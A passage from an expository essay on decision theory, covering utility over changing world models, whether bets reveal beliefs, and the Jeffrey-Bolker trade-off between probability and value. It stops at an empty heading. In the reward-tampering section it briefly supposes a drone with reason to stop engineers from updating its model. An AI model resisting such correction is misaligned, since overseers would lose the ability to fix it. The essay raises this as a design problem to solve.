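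An agent could avoid such crises with a utility function over observations, since its sensors can stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for that.

### The button that can always wait

A utility function might avoid these problems if it applied to complete descriptions of the universe, down to the last particle. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (abramdemski, 2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues against this view, which he calls "reductive utility". If the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The view also requires that a computer could calculate the utility of any world to any desired accuracy, which Demski thinks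 rules out some reasonable preferences.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can read the digits in order and output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if the agent never presses the button, the program can never output −10, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. So no program can compute even this simple utility function.

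Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent assigns values directly to propositions such as "I press the button today" and needs no utility function over complete worlds. For example, suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on, so its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. Because pressing the button is worth 10, the agent presses it at once, without evaluating an endless string.

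In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that a utility function over microscopic physics creates a problem when an agent's understanding of physics changes. But she argues that Jeffrey's theory is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. It isn't sufficient because Demski would still have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises the values it assigns them as it learns. Without that, an agent that values "the room is at 20 degrees" has the same problem as de Blanc's agent when its concept of temperature changes.

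Kosoy also doubts that the theory handles the button as easily as Demski suggests. Suppose we choose a computer program at random by flipping coins, and the button goes down on day *n* exactly if the program halts at step *n*. We can simulate this day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button ever goes down to any desired accuracy, because that is the probability that a random program ever halts. An agent that assigns values to propositions therefore couldn't compute the value of this one. Her example shows that Demski's method works for some probability distributions but not others. Kosoy is also unconvinced that anyone needs such preferences, and points out that there may be no best policy for utility functions of this kind.

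To show that the theory isn't necessary, Kosoy cites *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, her work with Alexander Appel, which keeps a utility function but defines it over the computations the universe runs and their results. Agents with different theories of physics can then still share a goal. In the original version, running more computations could never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction with new definitions. The goal still depends on a model of the world, because the approach adopts one very general description of the world in advance, and goals expressed in other terms need translating into it.

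Kosoy and Demski also disagree about whether human values fit any fixed description. Kosoy suggests defining utility over familiar things such as people, and letting the agent learn physics as a more detailed description of them. Demski replies that people switch between very different ways of describing the world, such as those of an economist and a hippie, and may never finish reconciling them. Kosoy would instead treat human preferences as changing over time, and have the AI learn how they change.

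### How far the goal can be separated

An engineer can still keep probabilities out of a utility function. One file can contain the drone's utilities, 1 for a delivery and −10 for a drop into traffic, and another can contain the probability that the drone's map is right. But the utility file also needs the concepts of a delivery and of traffic, and a way to recognise them in whatever model the drone has learned. A utility function over observations needs only a list of possible sensor readings, but then the engineer must rely on her own beliefs about what those readings indicate.

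Changing a drone's beliefs can accidentally change its goal, even if the two are stored in separate files. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the utility function takes the agent's beliefs as a list of numbers. Suppose the drone's model represents 90% confidence that the box is on the doorstep, and 10% that it is on the highway, as (0.9, 0.1). If engineers retrain the model and the new version lists the highway first, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still treats the first number as the probability of the doorstep will now favour leaving pizzas on the highway. A drone that foresaw this could have a reason to stop the engineers from updating its model, unless they updated the utility function to match or designed the drone to ignore future model changes when it plans.

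## Can an agent's beliefs be read off from its choices?

If a drone turns back from a marked address, an observer can't tell from that one flight whether it doubted its map or put a very high penalty on dropping its load in traffic. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to separate beliefs from utilities by offering an agent many choices, especially bets. If someone would rather win 10 dollars if it rains than if a coin lands heads, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Jean Baccelli explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017) that a bettor tries only to benefit from how the world goes, without changing it. Bets also have an advantage over asking people what they believe, since they concern the beliefs that a person is ready to act on.

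De Finetti's method worked for people who value every extra dollar equally. Savage's theorem also covers people who are cautious or adventurous with money, but only if their attitude is the same in every state of the world. Savage gets unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and this assumption can easily be false.

### Two people who make the same bets

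Ann sells ice cream. She thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not, and because she earns nothing on wet days, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if it rains. Bea works in an office, and a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather. She thinks the probability of rain is 2/3. Now offer each of them a bet that wins *w* dollars if it rains and loses *l* dollars if it stays dry:

$$\text{Ann: } \tfrac12 \cdot 2w - \tfrac12 \cdot l = \frac{2w-l}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Bea: } \tfrac23 \cdot w - \tfrac13 \cdot l = \frac{2w-l}{3}$$

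Both women accept a bet exactly when 2*w* is greater than *l*. Ann's expected utility is always one and a half times Bea's, so they also rank any set of such bets in the same order. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same whatever the weather will conclude that both women put the chance of rain at 2/3. The observer would be wrong about Ann, and could not discover the mistake by offering more bets on the weather.

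When the utility of the same prize varies with the state in which the agent receives it, economists speak of *state-dependent utility*. Ann's case follows a general recipe. Start with any probabilities *P*(*s*) and utilities *U<sub>s</sub>*(*x*), where *s* is a state and *x* is a prize. Pick any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the utilities in that state by it. Finally, rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1:

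$$Q(s) = \frac{a(s)\,P(s)}{\sum_t a(t)\,P(t)}, \qquad V_s(x) = \frac{U_s(x)}{a(s)}$$

In each state *a*(*s*) cancels out, so the rescaling multiplies the expected utility of every act by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. With *a* = 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, the recipe turns Ann's beliefs and utilities into Bea's. Other values of *a* give other beliefs. For example, Ann's bets also fit someone who thinks the chance of rain is only 1% but values a dollar 198 times as much in the rain as in dry weather. Baccelli concludes that an observer can safely infer very little from such choices. If an agent cares which prize it would get in some event, it must give that event a probability above zero, but its choices don't show which of two such events it thinks is more likely.

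Elias Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't solve the problem. A common method is the *quadratic scoring rule*, which pays less the further a forecast is from what happens. Suppose we ask Ann for the probability *r* that it will rain, and pay her 10 − 10(1 − *r*)² dollars if it rains and 10 − 10*r*² dollars if it doesn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, she would do best by reporting her real belief, 1/2. But because she needs the money more when it rains, she does best by reporting 2/3, as Bea does.

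### Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation

Robert Aumann raised this problem in letters to Savage, which Jacques Drèze later made public. In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli adds that Mr Smith might be a surgeon, so that his wife has a good reason to want his opinion. She could ask him to bet on the operation, but his bets would also depend on what money would be worth to him without her. Baccelli works through four ways he might react to her death, assuming each time that *x* dollars have a utility of *x* if she lives:

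| If she died, he would be | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His real probability that she dies | Probability that his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | depends on the size of the prize |
| ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | lower than for an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | 0 |
| downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose the cautious husband can bet either on his wife's death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the unlikely event is the better bet, with an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 against 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, her death is the better bet, with an expected utility of 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The ascetic husband, who would rather have no money if she died, prefers a bet on something impossible to a bet on her death.

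These two husbands break Savage's axioms, and an observer who offered them enough bets would notice the violations. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, so the observer infers a precise but wrong probability from their bets. The downhearted husband is in Ann's position, except that money is worth less to him in the bad state, not more.

Savage answered by describing the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith would then be choosing between outcomes such as "50 dollars and she has died" and "50 dollars and she has lived", rather than between sums of money. These can differ in utility without breaking any axiom. But Savage's theorem then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about an act that produces "50 dollars and she has lived" in every state, including those in which the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that the new description rules out state-dependent utility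 by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

That was reasonable for someone who wanted to predict choices. Tsakas stresses that all these combinations of probabilities and utilities give the same predictions about the choices in question. The differences between them matter when we want the beliefs for another purpose. Mrs Smith, for instance, wants her husband's medical opinion so that she can make her own decision, with her own utilities. Similarly, an engineer might want a drone's estimate of how likely a map is to be wrong in order to decide whether to redraw it.

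### Evidence beyond choices

One way to distinguish Ann from Bea is to ask them about choices that nobody could actually offer them. In Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's method, Ann would compare outcomes such as "it rains and I have 10 dollars" and "it is dry and I have 20 dollars", and lotteries between them. Each lottery has a stated probability of rain, so her answers don't depend on her own forecast. If her answers show that money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, we can divide the 2 to 1 odds on rain implied by her bets by two, and conclude that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely.

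This method would also recover the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It can't recover the devastated husband's probability, because no prize matters to him if his wife dies. It can at least show that he is indifferent because he doesn't care about the money, rather than because he is certain that she will live.

These comparisons, however, are not choices. Ann can prefer a dry day with 20 dollars to a wet day with 10, but she can't choose the weather. Baccelli argues that every complete solution will need evidence of this kind, at least when the agent can't influence the events. The argument is straightforward for the downhearted husband, since a man with different beliefs and ordinary utilities would make the same choices. It is more tentative for agents who break Savage's axioms. Baccelli describes an agent whose utility for money is *x*, −*x*, √*x* or −√*x*, depending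 on which of four events occurs, and knows of no method that could find the agent's probabilities from choices alone.

Tsakas proposes a method for inferring an agent's belief about one event using only ordinary bets on another. In his example, a man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She values money more if he recovers, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. Suppose he enters a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and she isn't told which he received. Tsakas calls the treatment a *proxy* and proposes asking her to bet on which one he got.

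We first offer her bets on whether he got the drug, on the understanding that we cancel them unless he recovers. Whether she wins or loses, she will be in the same state, with a healthy husband, so the extra value of money in that state makes no difference to the odds she accepts. Suppose her bets imply an 80% probability that he got the drug if he recovers. Similar bets, which count only if he remains paralysed, imply a probability of 40%. Let *q* be her probability that he will recover. Since she knows that the overall chance of getting the drug is 50%,

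$$0.8\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } q = 0.25$$

This gives her probability for every combination:

| | He recovers | He remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The 25% includes the help she expects from the drug. We want the probability she would have assigned without the trial, which is the same as the one she assigns given that he got the placebo. That probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%.

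The method relies on four assumptions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received. This would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects, for example.
- Learning that he got the placebo would leave her with the belief she had before the trial.
- Her own probability that he got the drug matches the announced 50%.
- She thinks the drug makes a difference. If both of her conditional probabilities were 50%, any value of *q* would fit.

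We can test only the last of these with bets, and only if we accept the first. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with others that are easier to defend. We can easily believe that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, but not that she doesn't care whether he recovers. For anyone worried about the placebo effect, Tsakas suggests another proxy, such as a gene that affects recovery and that half of all men carry.

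The proxy method doesn't overturn Baccelli's conclusion, because an observer who knew only the wife's choices could not tell whether the first three assumptions were true. The method makes good use of what we already know about her, and this may be enough in practice.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

Ann and Bea have different beliefs, but both women's beliefs obey the laws of probability, and both maximise expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break those laws, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

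Zynda's construction replaces each probability *P*(*E*) with *b*(*E*) = 9*P*(*E*) + 1. An impossible event then gets a 1 and a certain event gets a 10. We also change the rule for evaluating an act, by subtracting each utility once after multiplying it by the degree of belief:

$$\text{value}(A) = \sum_s \big[\, b(s)\,U(\text{outcome of } A \text{ in } s) - U(\text{outcome of } A \text{ in } s) \,\big]$$

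In the earlier umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.6, so *b* is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 either way, so its new value is (32 − 5) + (23 − 5) = 45. Leaving it has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its new value is 0 + (46 − 10) = 36. These values are nine times the old expected utilities of 5 and 4. Every act's new value is nine times its old one, so the agent makes the same choices. But its degrees of belief are not probabilities, because those for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while its degree of belief that it will be one or the other is 10.

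Zynda concluded that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Christopher Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, discuss his proposal that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by all representations of her preferences. On this proposal, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely.

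Meacham and Weisberg object that ranking a person's beliefs by confidence leaves out too much. Hardly anyone would need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien might take longer, presumably because the two probabilities are closer together. But if only the order of a person's beliefs is real, we can't say that two probabilities are closer together, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

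Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to keep these facts without treating Zynda's numbers as a rival theory of the mind. We could add 1 to the number for every plank's length in metres without changing the planks, as long as we also changed the rule for calculating their combined length. Planks of 2 and 3 metres would get the numbers 3 and 4, and the rule "add the numbers and subtract 1" would give 6, the new number for 5 metres. Zynda's construction similarly changes the scale for belief and adjusts the rule to fit, so on Elliott's view it describes the same beliefs. The new numbers still represent the size of the gap between two beliefs, just as the new plank numbers represent the difference in length between two planks.

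The philosopher Alan Hájek had given a shorter reply to Zynda in 2008, which he called "perhaps flat-footed". He argued that the view that rational degrees of belief are probabilities includes the laws of probability by definition, so a function that breaks those laws doesn't count. Elliott thinks this works only if there is a single correct set of numbers for a person's beliefs. But beliefs are not numbers. They may be patterns of connections in the brain, which different sets of numbers can describe equally well.

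Elliott treats state-dependent utility differently. A change of scale must give equal numbers to any two events that had equal numbers on the old scale. Ann gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, but the description that makes her look like Bea gives them 2/3 and 1/3, so it is not a change of scale. If degrees of belief are real, Ann's therefore differ from Bea's, even though they bet alike.

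### Are beliefs anything over and above preferences?

Elliott uses the name *constructivists* for people who accept the orthodox reading of decision theory, on which preferences come first. For a constructivist who counts only choices as evidence of preference, there is no further fact about whether Ann's probability is 1/2 or 2/3. We may describe both women as having a probability of 2/3 because it is simpler to treat money as worth the same in every state, but this is a convention. The view works well enough if we want to predict their bets, but it is much less satisfying for Mrs Smith, who wants to know her husband's medical opinion. A constructivist could answer her by also counting as preferences the comparisons that Karni and Schmeidler use, but would then have to give up the idea that preferences are just dispositions to choose.

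Meacham and Weisberg give a more general argument against defining beliefs by preferences. They note that we could describe a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Savage's method would assign him his old beliefs, which he no longer has. They argue that calling such a mind impossible adds a claim about psychology that Savage's theorem doesn't prove. Engineers could easily create a similar mismatch in a drone by computing its choices in advance, storing them in a table, and then replacing its map without updating the table.

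If the constructivist's claim is about how people's minds actually work, there is evidence against it. Many people would drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill but not on a 2,295-dollar computer, and psychologists have found many other choices that are hard to reconcile with expected utility. If the claim is instead a definition, then people whose preferences break the axioms have no degrees of belief. Those who do have them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

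In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all things. He can be confident that the mountain he sees across a valley is Everest, but he has no preferences from which anyone could infer this belief.

*Realists* hold that degrees of belief are psychological states in their own right and help cause an agent's preferences. They can say that Ann and Bea differ, that Holmes's beliefs have changed and that the monk has beliefs. But they can't use Savage's theorem to find out what those beliefs are because, as Easwaran notes, nothing in such theorems shows that the probabilities constructed from an agent's preferences are its degrees of belief. Realists need other evidence, and for people there is plenty. Meacham and Weisberg mention the links between belief and perception, memory, anger and fear. For example, a man's fear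 for his wife may reveal more about what he thinks her chances are than his bets do.

Evidence of a machine's beliefs may be in its code. If a planning drone multiplies a stored 0.95 by the utility of a delivery, a realist can say that its confidence in the map is 0.95, even though its flights are consistent with many other levels of confidence. If a drone instead follows a learned table, a realist would first want to find something inside it that functions as a belief.

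## Is the division between belief and value real or a matter of notation?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why people divide an agent's preferences into beliefs and values. Finding a stored probability in a drone's code would not answer that question. People usually treat beliefs as more objective than values. Dai wondered whether all rational minds make this division or whether it is an accident of human evolution, and he thought nobody understood the matter well enough to say.

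He split the question in two. The first is why preferences have the structure that expected utility requires, in which what an agent wants in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The second is why we describe preferences with that structure using one function for probability and another for utility. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that other descriptions fit the same preferences, including some that mix probability and utility.

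### Jeffrey's formula

The mixing is easiest to see in Jeffrey's decision theory, where an agent values propositions and an act is just a proposition that it can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives his formula for the value, or *desirability*, of a proposition *p*:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\, Des(p_i)$$

Here the *p<sub>i</sub>* are the different ways in which *p* could be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends that might give the swimmer cramp. If the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and the chance of cramp is 10%, the desirability of the swim is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp might drown or reach the shore. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who worked out the axioms for Jeffrey's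 theory, assumed that every proposition can be divided further like this, so every value in the theory involves probabilities.

### Turning beliefs into values

Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) rewrites the formula with a new quantity, *Q* = *P* × *V*, where *P* is the probability of an event and *V* is its desirability. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls the same product "discounted desirability". Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, later developed a geometric version, which Demski wrote up in 2018. It represents each event as an arrow that goes *P* units right and *Q* units up, so the event's value is the arrow's slope, *Q*/*P*. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

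An agent prefers the event whose arrow has the higher slope. Rotating all the arrows together around the origin changes every slope but keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as all the arrows still point to the right. The rotated arrows therefore describe the same preferences with different probabilities and values.

For example, suppose a traveller has to choose between a left path and a right path, and thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the first world, the left path leads to a rich city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Jeffrey's theory also gives probabilities to her own actions, so let her think that she is equally likely to go either way. Each combination of path and world then has a probability of 1/4. Turning the picture 30 degrees anticlockwise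 gives

$$P' = P\cos 30^\circ - Q\sin 30^\circ, \qquad Q' = P\sin 30^\circ + Q\cos 30^\circ$$

The new probabilities add up to 0.866, so we divide both *P*′ and *Q*′ by that number, which leaves the slopes unchanged:

| | *P* | *Q* | *V* | New *P* | New *Q* | New *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first world (city) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.394 | 3.73 |
| Right, first world (bandits) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.106 | −0.27 |
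| Left, second world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| Right, second world (village) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.269 | 1.51 |
| **Go left** | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.414 | 0.97 |
| **Go right** | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.164 | 0.29 |

The traveller goes left on either description. But she originally thought her path was independent of which world she was in, and on the new description the two are correlated. The probability that she is in the first world is now 25% if she goes left and 69% if she goes right. She still goes left because the city is now worth much more.

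### When the rotation is possible

Bolker proved which changes of this kind leave an agent's preferences intact. If we set the average value of all the possibilities to 0, as it is for the traveller, Broome's statement of the result amounts to

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(1 + c\,V(A)\big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{a\,V(A)}{1 + c\,V(A)}$$

*a* can be any positive number, and *c* any number that keeps 1 + *cV*(*A*) positive for every event *A*. The table uses a *c* of about −0.577 and also adds a constant to every value, which doesn't change the preferences. As we turn the picture further, the probability of reaching the city falls, and would reach zero at 45 degrees. Turning the picture clockwise reduces the probability of meeting the bandits in the same way. The traveller's picture can therefore turn by any angle less than 45 degrees in either direction.

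If an agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0, because any other *c* would make some probability negative. The agent therefore has only one set of probabilities. Broome notes, however, that it is unclear what is special about such an agent's preferences.

The formula also shows that some beliefs are not a matter of notation even when rotation is possible. If two events are equally good, rotation changes their probabilities by the same factor. For example, each of the traveller's two worlds has an average value of 0, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. But when two events differ in value, the descriptions can differ on which is more likely, according to the encyclopedia.

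Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same preferences between pieces of news. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) describes the difference between such combinations as a trade between optimism and contentment. In its example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. Suppose she thinks these outcomes are equally likely and gives them utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Her preferences would be the same if she gave them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1. With the second set of numbers, she is more optimistic about her paper but would also be more content with a revision. In both cases, she would welcome the news "accepted or rejected" exactly as much as "revise".

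But some preferences would reveal what Eve believes. If she preferred acceptance to revision and revision to rejection, but would rather hear "revised or rejected" than "accepted or rejected", she must think revision is more likely than acceptance. If acceptance were at least as likely, "accepted or rejected" would give her at least as good a chance of a better outcome. *Bayesian Utility* uses a similar example to show that we can't fix the probabilities arbitrarily and then explain every preference by adjusting the utilities.

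Savage's axioms rule out rotation. They require the probability of each world to be independent of the agent's act, but on the new description the traveller's path is evidence about which world she is in. Savage's theory also uses her preferences about many acts that she can't perform. Suppose one coin toss would send her to the city or the bandits, another would send her to the village or the swamp, and she considers both coins fair whatever the prizes. Both gambles are worth 0 by her original values, but by the new ones the first is worth 1.73 and the second 0.79, so at most one description can fit her preference between them. Samet and Schmeidler reach a similar result by comparing many acts that attach different outcomes to the same states. If the agent's attitudes across all these acts are consistent, a single pair of probabilities and utilities fits them.

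Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it doesn't need such gambles, since a coin toss can't decide tomorrow's weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that Savage's method requires agents to rank acts they consider absurd, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. So we can have unique probabilities, but only if the agent has preferences about things it may think impossible.

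### Probabilities that include values

Financial traders routinely use probabilities that include some value. Suppose a share will be worth $120 after a good year and $60 after a bad one, the two are equally likely, and traders can borrow without interest. The share will be worth $90 on average, but it sells for only $80 because investors need money more in bad years. The *risk-neutral probability* of a good year is the number *q* that makes the average equal to the price:

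$$120\,q + 60\,(1-q) = 80, \qquad \text{so } q = \tfrac13$$

Traders can use this number to price other assets. An option to buy the share for $90 at the end of the year will be worth $30 if the year is good and nothing if it is bad, so its price should be 30 × 1/3 = $10. Traders don't need to know the real probability of a good year, because anyone can borrow $30, add $10 and buy half a share for $40. After repaying the loan, they will have $30 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, exactly as if they had bought the option.

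The prices fit either a probability of 1/2 with money worth twice as much in a bad year, or a probability of 1/3 with money worth the same in both. The two descriptions are related by the rescaling that made Ann's bets on the weather look like Bea's, not by a Jeffrey rotation. Both give the same price for the option, but a bank that wants to know how often its customers will have a bad year should use 1/2.

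Some people go further and treat every probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about a possible world. Dai's *updateless* decision theory fits this view. The agent chooses a plan by considering what the plan would bring about in every world, without first deciding which world is real. Dai gives an example with three boxes. One visibly contains an apple and another an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny and contains one fruit or the other, depending on a coin toss. An ordinary expected utility maximiser has no reason to pay for the third box. An updateless agent might, if it prefers having an apple in one world and an orange in the other to having the same fruit in both. In that case, Dai says, the agent has no belief about which of the two worlds is real. More generally, an agent whose preferences about one world depend on what happens in another may not have separate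 beliefs about the worlds.

Treating probability as a measure of how much you care about each possibility is most natural when all the possibilities are real. A commenter on Dai's post imagines that someone splits you into 1,000,001 copies. A million wake up in one hotel and the last wakes up in another. If you care equally about every copy, you should act as if you were almost certainly in the first hotel. If you care equally about each hotel, you should act as if the chance were 50%. Since there are copies in both hotels, it isn't obvious that one answer is correct. Rain forecasts are different because they can be checked against the weather. If a forecaster repeatedly gives rain a 10% chance because she cares little about wet days, and it rains on half the days she forecasts, her forecasts were bad.

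### Learning and communication

Several replies to Dai suggest that beliefs are the part of an agent that changes as it learns, while its values stay the same. One example is a dog that is poked with a hot poker when it barks, and barks less afterwards. A commenter said that the dog now values barking less. Another replied that the dog dislikes pain as much as ever, and has learned that barking leads to it. A third thinks the dog's brain may just weaken the connections that trigger barking, which doesn't clearly count as a change in belief or in value.

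Even for an ideal agent, learning doesn't show which description is right, because, as *Bayesian Utility* points out, *P* and *Q* respond to evidence by the same rule. Suppose the traveller hears a rumour that has a 30% chance of spreading in the first world and 70% in the second. On the original description, the value of going left falls from 0.25 to −0.05, and that of going right rises from −0.25 to 0.05. On the rotated description, the new values are 0.51 for left and 0.65 for right, so she now goes right on both. On both descriptions, her beliefs change while the values of the city, the bandits, the village and the swamp stay the same.

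Keeping the utility function fixed is still convenient. One reply to Dai is that an agent with two probability functions would have to update both, while an agent with a probability function and a utility function does half the work because it updates only the first.

People also sometimes revise what they want after reflection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to cover this. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each at first sees sharing it as no better than fighting for it. They then realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that is better for both. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to benefit from refining its values like this. They argue that such refinement is more than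 learning facts, although the orange example could also be described as two people discovering an option they had overlooked.

A better way to tell the descriptions apart is to compare their probabilities with how often each outcome occurs. Suppose many travellers came to such forks, the two worlds were equally common, and everyone chose a path by tossing a coin. About half of those who went left would reach the city. The original probabilities match this, but someone who used the rotated ones as forecasts would expect only a quarter to reach it.

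Forecasts that don't depend on the speaker's tastes are also easier to share. Another reply to Dai suggests that evolution favoured people who started with similar beliefs and kept their differences in their values. An expert can then state her conclusions without passing on all her evidence. If the traveller used the rotated description and said, "If I go left, we're probably in the second world", a companion would have to know how much she liked cities before he could use her forecast. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the advantages of living with others, so a solitary agent might not have the same reason to keep beliefs and values separate.

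Another response is to define probability before utility. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, and James Joyce argued that beliefs that break those laws are less accurate than they could be. Neither argument relies on what anyone wants. But the traveller's rotated probabilities also obey the laws, so the laws alone can't rule them out. The encyclopedia describes another proposal by Joyce, which supplements Jeffrey's axioms with the agent's own judgements of which events are more likely. Under suitable conditions on these judgements, the probabilities become unique. For example, if the traveller judges that reaching the city is as likely as meeting the bandits, the rotated description is wrong about her. This works only for an agent that has such judgements apart from its preferences.

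### Correcting beliefs and respecting values

The question mattered to Dai because of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should do. The AI would work out what an ideal version of humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones, but it would treat their values with much more respect. The AI would therefore need a way to tell which parts of a person's preferences are beliefs.

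Suppose an AI advises the traveller and knows that the first world has a probability of 0.3, whichever path she takes. It keeps her values and replaces her probabilities with its own:

| | Go left | Go right | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05 | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.05 | right |
| Rotated values | 0.3 × 3.73 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 1.16 | 0.3 × (−0.27) + 0.7 × 1.51 = 0.98 | left |

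The two descriptions fitted her preferences equally well before the correction, but now lead to opposite advice. When she heard the rumour, which also reduced the probability of the first world to 0.3, both implied that she should go right. The AI could therefore avoid the problem by giving her evidence and letting her update, at least if she updates correctly, instead of overwriting her probabilities.

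One commenter told Dai that the choice of description does not matter because it does not change the agent's behaviour. Dai replied that, if so, this would seem to count against Yudkowsky's proposal.

Real disagreements can have the same structure. In *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, April thinks that research on AI alignment has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% and the value at 100 trillion lives. Both expect the research to save the equivalent of a billion lives, so they both fund it. If the true chance were 1%, correcting April's belief would cut her estimate to 100 million lives, while correcting Autumn's would raise hers to a trillion. An adviser who saw only their donations could not tell which correction to make.

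Economists considered a similar plan for governments. On the *ex post* approach, which Broome had once defended, a government should respect people's preferences about final outcomes but not their preferences about risky policies, because those also depend on what people believe. Broome later raised the powerful objection that preferences about outcomes also depend on beliefs. For example, someone may want to swim partly because she thinks she is unlikely to drown. He didn't think the objection was necessarily conclusive, since outcomes might be defined as complete possible worlds, which leave nothing uncertain. A government would then need to know how people value entire worlds, and Demski doubts that agents need to have such values.

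## Can a goal be written as a kind of belief?

Rotating the traveller's arrows changed her beliefs and values together, but she still had both. Two other proposals are attempts to describe an agent using beliefs alone. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, the goal of delivering a pizza is like a prediction, "I will see the box on the right doorstep", and the agent acts to make it come true. In the *desire-as-belief thesis*, from philosophy, the belief is instead "it would be good if the box were on the right doorstep", and a rational agent wants the box there exactly as much as it believes this.

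### Acting to make a prediction come true

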